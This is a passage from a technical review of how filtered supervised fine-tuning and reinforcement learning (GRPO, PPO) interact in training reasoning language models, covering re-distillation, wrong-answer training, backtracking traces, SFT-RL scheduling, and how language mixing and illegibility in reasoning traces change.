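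Chen and colleagues tested their method on 7B and 32B Qwen models, where it significantly outperformed filtered fine-tuning and matched or beat GRPO. They conclude that online filtered fine-tuning lags behind RL largely because it discards wrong answers. They also prove that their method and GRPO give the same update when each batch comes from the current model.

Training on wrong answers alone is less useful on other models. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) again trained on right and wrong answers separately, using three models, and compared the results with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on either kind alone improved the training reward, but less than training on both. On a 7B Qwen model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, either kind alone hurt performance, and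 only the combination improved it consistently.

When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained only on correct responses, it learned to guess answers without step-by-step reasoning. A correctness filter can therefore select against written reasoning altogether if guesses succeed often enough. Training the model only on wrong responses eventually made it produce garbled characters, because repeated penalties kept moving probability toward irrelevant tokens.

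Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, offer a reason for the mixed results. They compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and logic puzzles, and found that training on wrong samples alone helps mainly when the model is already good at the task. It fails on unfamiliar tasks, where standard RL still works. This fits the example with tokens A, B and C, because a penalty shifts probability to tokens that were already likely. If those are also wrong, the model learns little from the penalty.

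Wrong responses may also contain many sound steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14B model on 19,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces that ended in a wrong answer. The fine-tuned model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on AIME 2024, and trailed a model trained on an equal number of correct traces by only 5–10% across benchmarks. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning therefore did not depend on the correctness filter, although the traces came from a much stronger model than the one being trained.

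A method that penalises every token in a wrong response also penalises its sound steps. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that GRPO sometimes barely raises the probability of some correct responses, or even lowers it, particularly when the wrong responses in the group are partly correct. Training on correct responses alone usually raised it much more. However, *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which near misses taught a model much more than random wrong answers. Both findings make sense if near misses help locate errors but GRPO cannot make full use of them, because it gives every token in a response the same score.

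*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that simply dropping wrong responses does not stabilise GRPO, and that in several cases performance fell below the baseline because the models overfitted to problems they could already solve.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the main designs. All scores are for single attempts.

| Study | Model and test | Attempts per problem in each round | Weights fine-tuned in each round | Filtered fine-tuning | Online RL |
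|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues | Llama 2 13B after SFT, GSM8K | 96 | Pretrained model | 53% | 51% (PPO) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 150M model, GSM8K | 64 | Pretrained model | Below 45% | 60% (PPO) |
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three benchmarks | 4 | Current model | 52.3% (RAFT) | 56.3% (GRPO) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 8 | Current model | 74.1% | 76.3% (GRPO) |

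Discarding wrong answers probably explains only part of the 15-point gap on the 150M model. In the two studies that resampled throughout training, it lowered single-attempt scores by two to four points, and RAFT++ recovered much of that loss. Restarting from the pretrained model every round doesn't explain the gap by itself either, since Havrilla and colleagues also did this, found it crucial for the best results, and still matched or beat PPO.

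The number of rounds may matter more. Without SFT, the Llama 2 models needed four or five rounds before accuracy levelled off, whereas the 150M model was trained for only three and may still have been improving. Model size could also contribute, but no study varied it widely while holding the rest of the design fixed.

The strength of the PPO baseline also differs. On Llama 2, PPO trained only a small set of added weights, which saves memory but may limit what the model can learn. It also started from a heavily fine-tuned model, while expert iteration went back to the pretrained one. When PPO started from the lightly fine-tuned 7B model, it solved 80% of problems at least once in 96 attempts, the same as expert iteration. PPO's single-attempt accuracy barely changed.

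Most filtered supervised rounds in developers' pipelines resemble expert iteration more than RAFT. DeepSeek, for example, trained on one fixed dataset from Dev2 and did not resample during the round. The Llama 2 results show that such rounds can add several points by themselves, so filtering as well as faithful copying could contribute to a modest gain like Dev3's 4.1 points on AIME.

Those gains may be smaller after a long RL stage, because the RL checkpoint has already had many chances to learn from its own correct answers. None of these experiments started from such a checkpoint. The closest case is the model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, which got worse when Tang and colleagues trained it further on correct responses alone. A pipeline that restarts from the base model avoids this further training, but its filter still selects from the range of solutions that the RL checkpoint can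 still produce.

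## Experiments on copying a reinforcement-learned model through its text

In the R1 pipeline, a base model trained on text from the RL checkpoint Dev2 reasoned about as well as Dev2 itself. But DeepSeek changed the problems, the filter and the data mix at the same step, so it is hard to tell how much of that performance came from copying. Smaller experiments isolate the effect of copying better. In others, the fine-tuned model goes through another RL stage, and a supervised round that had raised its score sometimes leads to a worse result after RL.

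### How much of the gain carries over

Chen, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*, tested a procedure called re-distillation. They trained a model with RL, sampled its responses and kept the correct ones. They then fine-tuned the original base model on those responses, which amounts to a filtered supervised round that restarts from the base model. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) on competition mathematics from the MATH dataset and on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from one statement by each character.

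The team began with a cold start on about 700 DeepSeek-R1 traces per task, which lowered accuracy from 1.0% to 0.2% on the puzzles and from 23.8% to 18.4% on a 500-problem MATH test. GRPO then raised the puzzle score to 82.0% in 125 steps and the MATH score to 58.0% in 150 steps.

Re-distillation recovered most of these gains without any RL on the new model. After training on 1,000 of the RL model's puzzle solutions, the base model scored 78.8% with the same response-length limit and 82.0% with twice that limit. On MATH, training on 496 solutions brought it to 54.4%. Those solutions came from step 50 of the RL run, which had reached 55.4% by step 100, so copying probably lost very little accuracy.

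As a control, the team fine-tuned the base model on DeepSeek-R1's answers to the same 1,000 puzzles. It scored only 17.0%, although R1 solves 96.8% of the test puzzles. The RL model's text was far better training material than text from this much stronger model. The RL model's text also no longer resembled R1's. The model had picked up a habit of writing "Wait" during the cold start but lost it between steps 20 and 40 of the puzzle run, so the base model trained on its text copied reasoning that RL had already reshaped.

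Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a much larger dataset in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*. They had an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, answer each of 34,000 questions eight times, which produced about 230,000 correct responses. For questions the RL model never solved, they added about 13,000 long traces in the style of DeepSeek-R1. The table compares the results of the two studies.

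| Test | Before training | After SFT on the RL model's text | RL model | Share of the gain copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 1.0% | 78.8% | 82.0% | 96% |
| MATH | 23.8% | 54.4% | 58.0% | 89% |
| Five visual reasoning benchmarks | 50.3% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 77% |

Most of the loss in the last row comes from one benchmark, MMStar, where accuracy fell by 3.8 points and the average response grew from 187 tokens to 1,999. On the other four, the copy stayed within a point of the RL model. The added long traces probably caused this, although they made up only about 5% of the examples. If so, training on a small amount of text in another style can change how a model answers questions quite unlike the ones paired with that text.

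In the best-known comparison of this kind, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's second supervised round, and the model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with RL scored 47.0%. The fine-tuned model came close to Dev2, which scored 74.0% and had generated most of the reasoning examples.

This is strong evidence that fine-tuning on text can transfer what a model learned through RL, but the teacher was much larger than the student, with 671 billion parameters. RL on the large model could find solutions that RL on the small one would rarely find. A developer who fine-tunes a model of the same size as the RL checkpoint does not have that advantage. The comparison therefore supports the distillation reading, but it does not show that a supervised round can improve on the RL stage before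 it.

### Sample effect and the limits of the proof

To explain why so few examples are enough, Chen, Gao and Wu define the "sample effect" of a training example. Let g be the direction in weight space that raises test accuracy fastest, and let r be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The effect of training on response y to problem x is then

$$V(x,y) = g \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad g = \mathbb{E}_{x',\, y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x',y')\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \,\big]$$

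where x′ ranges over the test problems. The gradient in the first formula is the step that SFT takes on this example, so V is large when that step points the same way as g. A small step of size η changes test accuracy by about ηV. With η = 0.001 and V = 20, for instance, accuracy rises by two percentage points.

The measure puts SFT and RL on one scale. The initial speed of RL is the average of rV over the model's own responses, and the speed of SFT is the average of V over the teacher's accepted responses. If the model is right 10% of the time on every problem, and its correct responses have the same average V as the teacher's, SFT is ten times as fast because nine in ten of the RL samples contribute nothing.

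They then ask which teacher would be best, with a penalty of weight β for straying from the current model. For two correct responses to the same problem, the best teacher π* satisfies

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{V(x,y_1) - V(x,y_2)}{\beta\, p^*(x)} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where p* is the teacher's pass rate. The best teacher favours solutions with a high effect on this particular student. Its accuracy matters only in combination with β, since the filter removes wrong answers anyway. That fits the puzzle experiment, in which R1 was the more accurate teacher and much the worse one.

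The last part of the argument is a theorem stating that RL raises the average effect of the model's correct responses at a rate no lower than the square of the rate at which accuracy rises. The theorem assumes tiny steps, negligible noise, and identical training and test problems. It also covers only the start of RL, whereas the checkpoints in the experiments came from steps 50 and 125.

The proof also mistakenly treats the pass rate as fixed while RL is changing it. If every problem had exactly one correct response, the filter would produce the same training data before and after RL, so its effect could not grow, contrary to the theorem. Restoring the missing term changes the rate to the variance of V among the correct responses to a problem, averaged over problems. This is never negative, so RL still can't make the filtered text worse at the outset. But RL only makes the text better if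 some correct solutions are more useful than others and RL shifts the model toward them.

The measurements are more encouraging than the proof, since the re-distilled examples had about twice the average effect of R1's traces on MATH. However, the measure misranked R1's traces against the dataset's short worked solutions. The team suspects this happened because models trained on R1's traces often run past the length limit before they answer. The method also needs an RL-trained model to generate the text, so it can't replace the first RL run.

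### Higher scores after SFT, lower scores after reinforcement learning

A supervised round must also leave the model able to learn from the RL that follows. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the score after SFT predicts the score after RL. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on traces from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, then applied GRPO. In one set of Llama 3 8B runs, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

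Some choices raised the score after SFT but lowered the score after RL. With Mistral NeMo 12B, eight passes through the same examples gave a better model than two passes after SFT, but a worse one after RL. Training on the shortest traces raised scores quickly during SFT, but the final model scored well below one trained on a random selection. With Qwen3 4B, repeated passes substantially improved the score after SFT but reduced the final score.

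For example, suppose model A solves 60% of problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, while model B solves 90% of problems half the time. A scores 60% and B scores 45%. GRPO can't improve A, because every group of responses is all correct or all wrong. On the problems B can solve, its groups are nearly always mixed, so GRPO can raise its score toward 90%.

Kang and colleagues therefore tried pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts, as a predictor. They drew n = 256 responses per problem and estimated it from the number correct, c:

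$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

A problem with four correct responses in 256 has a 69% chance of a success within 64 attempts, so pass@64 picks up abilities that rarely show up in a single attempt. When the team varied the number of examples and passes over them, the rank correlation between pass@64 and the final score was 0.95 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.78 for pass@1. The loss on held-out traces predicted the final score almost as well as pass@64. This loss rises when a model starts to memorise its examples, and models with a higher loss gained less from RL.

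Outside teachers wrote all of these traces, but the warning probably also applies to self-generated ones. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained only on its own correct responses improved on single attempts but stopped solving some problems it had occasionally solved before. A developer who judges a round of filtered fine-tuning by the score right after it may miss that loss. Filters that favour short traces, as in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, are worth checking for the same problem.

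Chen, Gao and Wu suggest that SFT has such a lasting influence because it changes how responses begin, which RL is slow to do. The value of an opening depends on everything the model writes after it, so it is hard for RL to reinforce good openings over bad ones until the later reasoning steps are reliable. In their MATH run, the places where the RL model differed most from its starting point moved from the end of the response toward the beginning as training went on. SFT changed the openings immediately, but after about 100 training steps some responses went back to the base model's original style.

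### Wrong traces, shuffled traces and backtracking

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, used a design close to a second cycle. They ran RL on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately for eight kinds of puzzle and had each resulting model write traces for new puzzles of the same kind. They then fine-tuned the original model on either the correct traces or the wrong ones and ran RL again.

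Starting from correct traces gave better final results than RL alone on nearly every task. Wrong traces changed the final score in the same direction as correct ones on every task except a puzzle about statements that refer to one another. The team suggests that the model mainly learns a format and a general approach from the traces, and that RL then corrects the errors. On this evidence, much of the supervised stage's effect on later RL does not depend on filtering for correctness. A wrong trace from an RL-trained model may still set the problem up properly and go wrong only near the end.

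Shuffling, in which the team paired each question with the trace and answer for another question, had a very different effect. The traces kept their form but had nothing to do with the problem, and RL recovered only a negligible reward before it stalled. A model trained this way learns to ignore the question, and RL seems unable to undo that. The comparison with wrong traces is loose, however, because search programs generated the shuffled traces.

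On Sudoku, the developers had no correct traces to use in a correctness-filtered round. The original model solved no test puzzles, and with RL alone the reward stayed at 0.1, the bonus for correct formatting. STaR has a similar limit, since it stalls on problems it can't solve.

Cai and colleagues got around this by generating traces with search programs and controlling how often the traces backtracked, meaning they entered a wrong branch, returned to the last valid point and continued from there. The team fine-tuned models on these traces and then ran RL. The table gives final accuracy on Arc 1D (inferring a rule for transforming a row of cells), Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) and Sudoku.

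| Puzzle and model | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D, Qwen2.5 3B | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Arc 1D, Qwen2.5 7B | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Arc 1D, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Countdown, Llama 3.2 3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
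| Sudoku, Qwen2.5 3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5 7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |
| Sudoku, Llama 3.2 3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

All three models did best when the training traces contained no backtracks for Arc 1D, one for Countdown and at least five for Sudoku. Two Sudoku scores were zero, which suggests that some runs collapsed, so the best number of backtracks for that task is uncertain. The Countdown result is clearer, since a single backtrack added 20 to 30 points to accuracy after RL.

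So the form of reasoning taught in a supervised stage can shape what the next RL stage achieves. This supports the part of the re-anchoring interpretation that treats the supervised stage as a point of control. But the control came from writing traces specifically to show the desired form of reasoning. RL alone mostly produced traces without backtracking on these puzzles, and filtering those traces would not have taught the model to backtrack.

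### Interleaving the two methods

Some researchers switch between SFT and RL much more often, within a single training run. They usually want to teach the model to solve problems it can't yet solve, so they need solutions from a stronger model. One example is ReLIFT, a method by Ma, Liang and colleagues. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop that uses pass rates to find unsolved problems, fine-tunes the model on expert solutions to them and then resumes RL. Over time, the set of unsolved problems shrinks. A supervised round on the model's own filtered traces instead covers problems the model sometimes solves, because it can't supply correct traces for the rest.

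Chen, Yu and colleagues tried several schedules for combining SFT and RL on their vision-language model. They generated the SFT traces with a model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, and kept the shortest correct trace of eight for each question. In the interleaved run, they applied the SFT loss only to questions that the current model never answered correctly, and the RL loss to the rest. When they applied the SFT loss to all questions, it dominated training and responses became much longer.

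| Training | Average on five visual reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| SFT only | 51.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 51.4% |
| Interleaved SFT and RL | 53.6% |
| Interleaved, with the expert traces gradually withdrawn | 54.9% |
| RL only | 55.1% |

On every benchmark, the interleaved model scored between the SFT-only and RL-only models. Its style was also in between. On one benchmark, the SFT model wrote "wait" about 249,000 times, the RL model never did, and the interleaved model used such words at an intermediate rate. SFT helped most on the hardest questions, but its long reasoning reduced accuracy on easy ones. None of the combinations kept both RL's accuracy on easy questions and the full benefit of SFT on hard ones.

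In that study, SFT followed by RL did no better than SFT alone, but Limozin and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics. They fine-tuned models on about 46,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, ran GRPO for 500 steps, and compared the result with five methods that mix SFT and RL. They reran two of these methods, ReLIFT and LUFFY, and used published scores for the other three. LUFFY adds expert traces to the model's own attempts during GRPO.

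| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B, five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| LUFFY | 46.3% | 14.4% |
| ReLIFT | 48.8% | 15.6% |
| Best of the five mixed methods | 53.2% | 21.5% |

Earlier papers reported that mixed methods beat SFT followed by RL. Limozin and colleagues trace much of this advantage to two software errors that weakened the SFT models those papers used as baselines. The more serious error was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into parts and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. When the optimiser ran in main memory instead of on the graphics processor, it received only the first part's gradient. With eight parts, seven eighths of the batch would have had no effect.

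The other error was that some training programs averaged the loss within each part of the batch and then averaged those results, although the parts contain different numbers of tokens. If one part has 100 response tokens and another has 10,000, each token in the first counts a hundred times as much as each token in the second. Correcting both errors raised the Qwen model's average score after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0%, and the DeepSpeed error accounted for most of the difference. The mixed methods ran on other software that the DeepSpeed error didn't affect, so the comparisons favoured them. The comparison for SRFT, the strongest mixed method on Qwen, was skewed instead by weaker settings for its SFT baseline, including a learning rate ten times lower than the others.

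The order may also matter. After SFT, the Llama model started RL with a training reward of about 60%, while LUFFY and ReLIFT never got above 30% in 500 steps. When a model fails nearly every problem, RL has little reward to learn from. The Qwen model reached 55.6% after only 50 RL steps following SFT, with less than half of ReLIFT's computation.

These results are limited because the team ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each and could not fully verify the SFT settings behind ReLIFT's published baseline. SRFT still led on tests of science and general knowledge, with 62.5% against 59.9%. Nobody in these studies tried a mixed method on a model that had already been through a sound SFT stage, which is when a developer would run later supervised rounds.

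The contrast with the vision-language study may come from the benchmarks, which included many easy questions about what an image shows. Software errors could also have contributed. Chen, Yu and colleagues ran SFT with LLaMA-Factory, which Limozin and colleagues list as affected by both errors. The loss-averaging error probably affected their SFT runs, but the DeepSpeed error would have done so only if they ran the optimiser in main memory.

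### Full cycles compared with one long run

Most of these experiments bear only indirectly on self-generated supervised rounds, because a different model wrote the traces.

| Experiment | Source of the traces | Bearing on self-generated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Gao and Wu, re-distillation | RL-trained version of the same base model | Direct |
| Chen, Yu and colleagues, SFT on the RL model's answers | RL-trained version of the same model, plus about 5% from a model trained on R1's traces | Mostly direct |
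| Cai and colleagues, correct and wrong traces | RL-trained versions of the same model | Direct |
| DeepSeek, 32B model | Mostly Dev2, a much larger model | Indirect |
| Kang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Indirect |
| Cai and colleagues, backtracking and shuffled traces | Search programs | Indirect |
| Chen, Yu and colleagues, schedules | Model trained on R1's traces | Indirect |
| Limozin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Indirect |

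None of these studies compares two or more full cycles with one long RL run at equal compute, and Zhipu did not report such a comparison for GLM-4.5's repeated cycle. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, January 2026), a survey, lists the scheduling and interleaving of SFT and RL among the open research questions.

Two of the experiments come close to comparing the methods with equal training. Cai and colleagues gave their second-cycle models the same number of gradient steps as the models trained with RL alone. But that count leaves out the earlier RL run that produced the traces, so the full cycle took roughly twice as much training. Continuing the first run for the same extra time might have helped just as much.

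Chen, Gao and Wu ran RL again on their re-distilled models. The MATH model reached 60.4% after 150 steps, compared with 58.0% for the first RL run at the same point. The puzzle model reached 84.4% after 25 steps, compared with 82.0% after 125 steps of the first run. Each gain is 12 problems on a test of 500, and the second puzzle run also allowed responses twice as long. Counting the RL that produced the traces, the two cycles took 200 steps on MATH and 150 on the puzzles, and the team did not continue the original runs that far. On MATH, RL on the instruction-tuned version of the same model also ended at 60.4%, so the second cycle may only have brought the model closer to a ceiling that longer RL would also have approached.

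## Whether readability survives the next reinforcement learning stage

A supervised round can keep a model's reasoning readable only if its effect on style lasts through the RL that follows. The experiments with a second RL stage mostly measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether the effect lasted. DeepSeek ran the most direct test, on a small model it had fine-tuned on readable traces. Other researchers have measured the readability of finished models.

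### DeepSeek's test of the language reward

For the test described in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek started from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on text from the R1 pipeline. DeepSeek identifies that text as the cold-start data in its description of the test, but as the 800,000 examples from the second supervised round in its general training notes. It had tried to keep mixed languages out of the reasoning in both datasets. DeepSeek then trained the model with RL for about 5,000 steps, once with the language consistency reward and once without.

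The model's language consistency stayed stable during training with the reward but fell gradually without it. The two versions scored comparably on AIME, but the one with the reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench.

Fine-tuning on readable traces therefore did not keep the language consistent by itself, but the decline was slow. DeepSeek's plot only goes down to 86%, so the model probably lost no more than 14 percentage points over the whole run. At an even pace, that would be less than five points in 1,700 steps, the length of R1's final RL stage. The same supervised round could therefore seem to preserve readability through a short RL stage but not through a long one.

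The test had no run that began from unfiltered traces, so it can't show how much the readable data helped. Consistency might have fallen further without that data. The score measures only language consistency, which is one part of readability, so a trace that stays in English can become repetitive or skip steps without changing its score. A much larger model might also drift at a different rate.

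The AIME result also bears on the theory that the erosion of readability depends on whether a model can learn to be as accurate in readable traces as in mixed ones. In this test, the model apparently could in mathematics and nearly could in programming, but its language still drifted without the reward. Mixed traces may have had a slight advantage during training, or the drift may have been random.

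### How often finished models switch languages

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted language switches in responses to 500 MATH problems, each asked in Chinese and in English. They ignored formulas, which look the same in both languages. The models trained for reasoning almost never switched languages on English questions. The table shows results for Chinese questions, including those for two Alibaba reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and its successor QwQ-32B.

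| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Tokens between switches | Tokens in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 668 | 1.42% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on R1's supervised data | 21.2% | 1,292 | 0.24% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes outcome RL | 77.4% | 217 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes outcome RL | 29.2% | 586 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and preference training | 8.4% | 3,575 | 0.08% |
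| R1-Zero | Outcome RL only | 10.9% | 7,049 | 0.82% |
| R1 | SFT and RL with a language reward | 27.1% | 688 | 0.38% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the closest example of a model straight after a filtered supervised round, because DeepSeek trained it with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. It wrote 0.24% of its tokens in another language, compared with 1.42% for its base model. It still switched languages at least once on a fifth of the problems, although DeepSeek had removed mixed-language traces from the reasoning data. A filter that allowed an occasional English word would leave this kind of switching in place.

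R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, which contradicts DeepSeek's account of the two models. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because they always sampled the most likely next token. DeepSeek avoids this method, having found that it makes long-reasoning models more repetitive and their scores less stable.

Which model mixes languages more also depends on the measure. R1 switched about ten times as often per token, but R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its text in the other language, so its rarer switches must have lasted longer. R1's frequent, brief switches are what one would expect from training with DeepSeek's language reward, which barely penalises a few foreign words.

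*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested more languages. The study identified the language of each line in a trace and calculated the entropy of the mix, which is zero when every line is in the same language. On Knights and Knaves puzzles, R1's entropy was 0.02 for English questions and 0.08 for Chinese ones, but 0.22 for Hindi and 0.48 for French. Mixing also increased with difficulty and was more common in science and mathematics than in other subjects.

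Fine-tuning on R1's data increased language mixing on average in all three models that Wang and colleagues compared with their starting points. The 32B Qwen model's average entropy, for example, rose from 0.17 to 0.26. On Chinese questions, however, its entropy fell from 0.26 to 0.09, which agrees with the drop in foreign tokens that Li and colleagues measured. One explanation is that a language filter mainly helps with the languages in the training data, which Wang and colleagues suspect was mostly English and Chinese. But the 14B and 70B models did not become more consistent in Chinese, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

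### Whether mixing languages helps

If traces that mix languages are right more often, outcome RL will reinforce them, as in the earlier worked example of drift. Li and colleagues found this pattern in a small model, Tina-Open-RS1. Mixing increased steadily over its RL checkpoints, and responses that switched languages did better than single-language responses in the same group, so GRPO reinforced the switching.

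To test whether mixing Chinese and English causes the higher accuracy, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words when it answered Chinese questions. Accuracy on MATH fell by 5.6 points, a statistically significant drop. On fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam, the same restriction raised accuracy. They think the model reasons better in Chinese on those questions but still switches to English by default.

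They also trained a small network, or probe, to predict from the model's internal activations whether a switch would help or harm. Using it to block some switches and force others raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH and 2.9 on the exam questions. These gains are uncertain because they varied a lot between random splits of the data. On the exam questions, the probe's score for telling helpful switches from harmful ones was also close to zero on average.

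Many of the language switches were short and practical, such as using the English word "undefined", which takes one token while its Chinese equivalents take two. Others followed a format, such as writing "wait" in English in the middle of Chinese reasoning. The model sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, but often still failed. A model could therefore benefit from some switches and make others purely from habit.

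Blocking a language also forces the model to write in a way it did not learn during training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could lower accuracy. DeepSeek's ablation is more relevant to a developer because DeepSeek trained the model to stay in one language. The model's performance in mathematics fell slightly or not at all.

Wang and colleagues make the best case that language mixing is a by-product of how models process language. They examined which word a model would favour if its output were read at each layer. For puzzles in Hindi, a 70B model fine-tuned on R1's data favoured Latin-script words in most of its layers, and Hindi script appeared only in the last ones. On harder puzzles, Latin script became more common both in the layers and in the written traces. The two increases were closely correlated, but across only seven difficulty levels, and difficulty could drive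 both.

They then restricted the script a model could use while reasoning. On Hindi questions, forcing Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning, while forcing Hindi script gave the worst results. On English and Chinese questions, staying in the native script worked about as well as no restriction. Allowing Latin and Chinese script together was no better than allowing just one. These results suggest that the benefit comes from reasoning in a language the model handles well rather than from mixing languages.

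This disagrees with the 5.6-point loss that Li and colleagues found for Chinese, but the two studies used different models. Li and colleagues tested QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages on 77% of Chinese problems. Wang and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on R1's data, which switch much less, and a model that rarely uses English loses little when English is banned.

More recent evidence for a benefit is weak. *x1* (2026) compares a multilingual reasoning model with the model it came from. On translated AIME problems, responses that had become more mixed showed a net gain of 0.85%, against 0.11% for those that had become less mixed. On easier problems the difference was tiny, with gains of 0.26% and 0.21%. The comparison shows only a correlation.

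How much accuracy a model loses by keeping its traces readable probably depends on the user's language. A filter or reward that keeps the reasoning in English for English questions may barely reduce accuracy, but one that keeps it in Hindi for Hindi questions could reduce accuracy a lot. In that case, RL without a language reward would put strong pressure on the model to undo the supervised round.

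### Illegible text and faulty hosting

Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that the reasoning traces of R1, R1-Zero and QwQ-32B on GPQA science questions often contained text that makes no sense in any language. The paper used GPT-4o to score how illegible each trace was. R1's traces averaged 4.30, and 29.4% of them scored 7 or higher.

Much of the R1 result seems to have come from the company hosting the model. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the researcher nostalgebraist reran the experiment with the same code on another host. Both runs used 100 questions, with three responses to each.

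| Host | Average illegibility | Scores of 5 or more | Scores of 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original run) | 4.31 | 34.9% | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.28 | 0.5% | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

On the new host, R1's output was easier to read and more accurate. The accuracy gap was largest on the questions that had produced the worst text in the original run. R1 got 78% of these wrong in the original run and 48% in the rerun. This suggests that the first host was running a damaged copy of the model, though nostalgebraist had no official DeepSeek deployment to compare it with. Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that the paper did not support some of its claims.

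*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes a second attempt to reproduce the result, which also found no garbled text from R1. QwQ-32B's text was as illegible as before, so a hosting fault is a less likely explanation for that model. However, different grading models scored the same traces differently. GPT-4o tended to give worse scores to traces with a lot of Chinese, although a second model translated samples of the Chinese and found almost all of it coherent. Traces in which QwQ backtracked or second-guessed itself also scored worse, though a person can still follow them, even if they may be tiring to read.

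Jose also tested whether QwQ used the illegible text. Accuracy fell when its traces were cut off where they became illegible and it had to answer from what remained. This doesn't prove that the illegible text was useful, because the cut also removed any sensible reasoning that came later. In a separate test with 100 responses to each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. In a reply to the rerun, Jose adds that illegible text could be better for a model than no text, but worse than clear reasoning.

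None of these tests compared checkpoints before and after RL, so they can't show whether RL caused the illegible text. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, a project from the AI safety research programme SPAR, came closer to testing this. It ran GRPO, with no reward for readability, on 1.5B and 7B models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's data. This is close to running RL after a round of supervised fine-tuning on filtered reasoning.

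At ordinary sampling temperatures, the traces usually stayed readable. On grade-school mathematics, the team had to raise the temperature to 1.5 and add a reward for randomness to get gibberish. At 1.3, or without that reward, there was little or none. On a larger and harder set of problems, a temperature of 1.5 produced gibberish without the reward, and some remained when the team later sampled from the model at a temperature of 1. Accuracy held up in both cases. The steps needed for the answer were still readable between the nonsense words, which did not appear to contribute to it.

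This looks more reassuring than DeepSeek's ablation, but one run on grade-school math lasted only 234 steps, versus about 5,000 for DeepSeek. The team also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which may limit drift.

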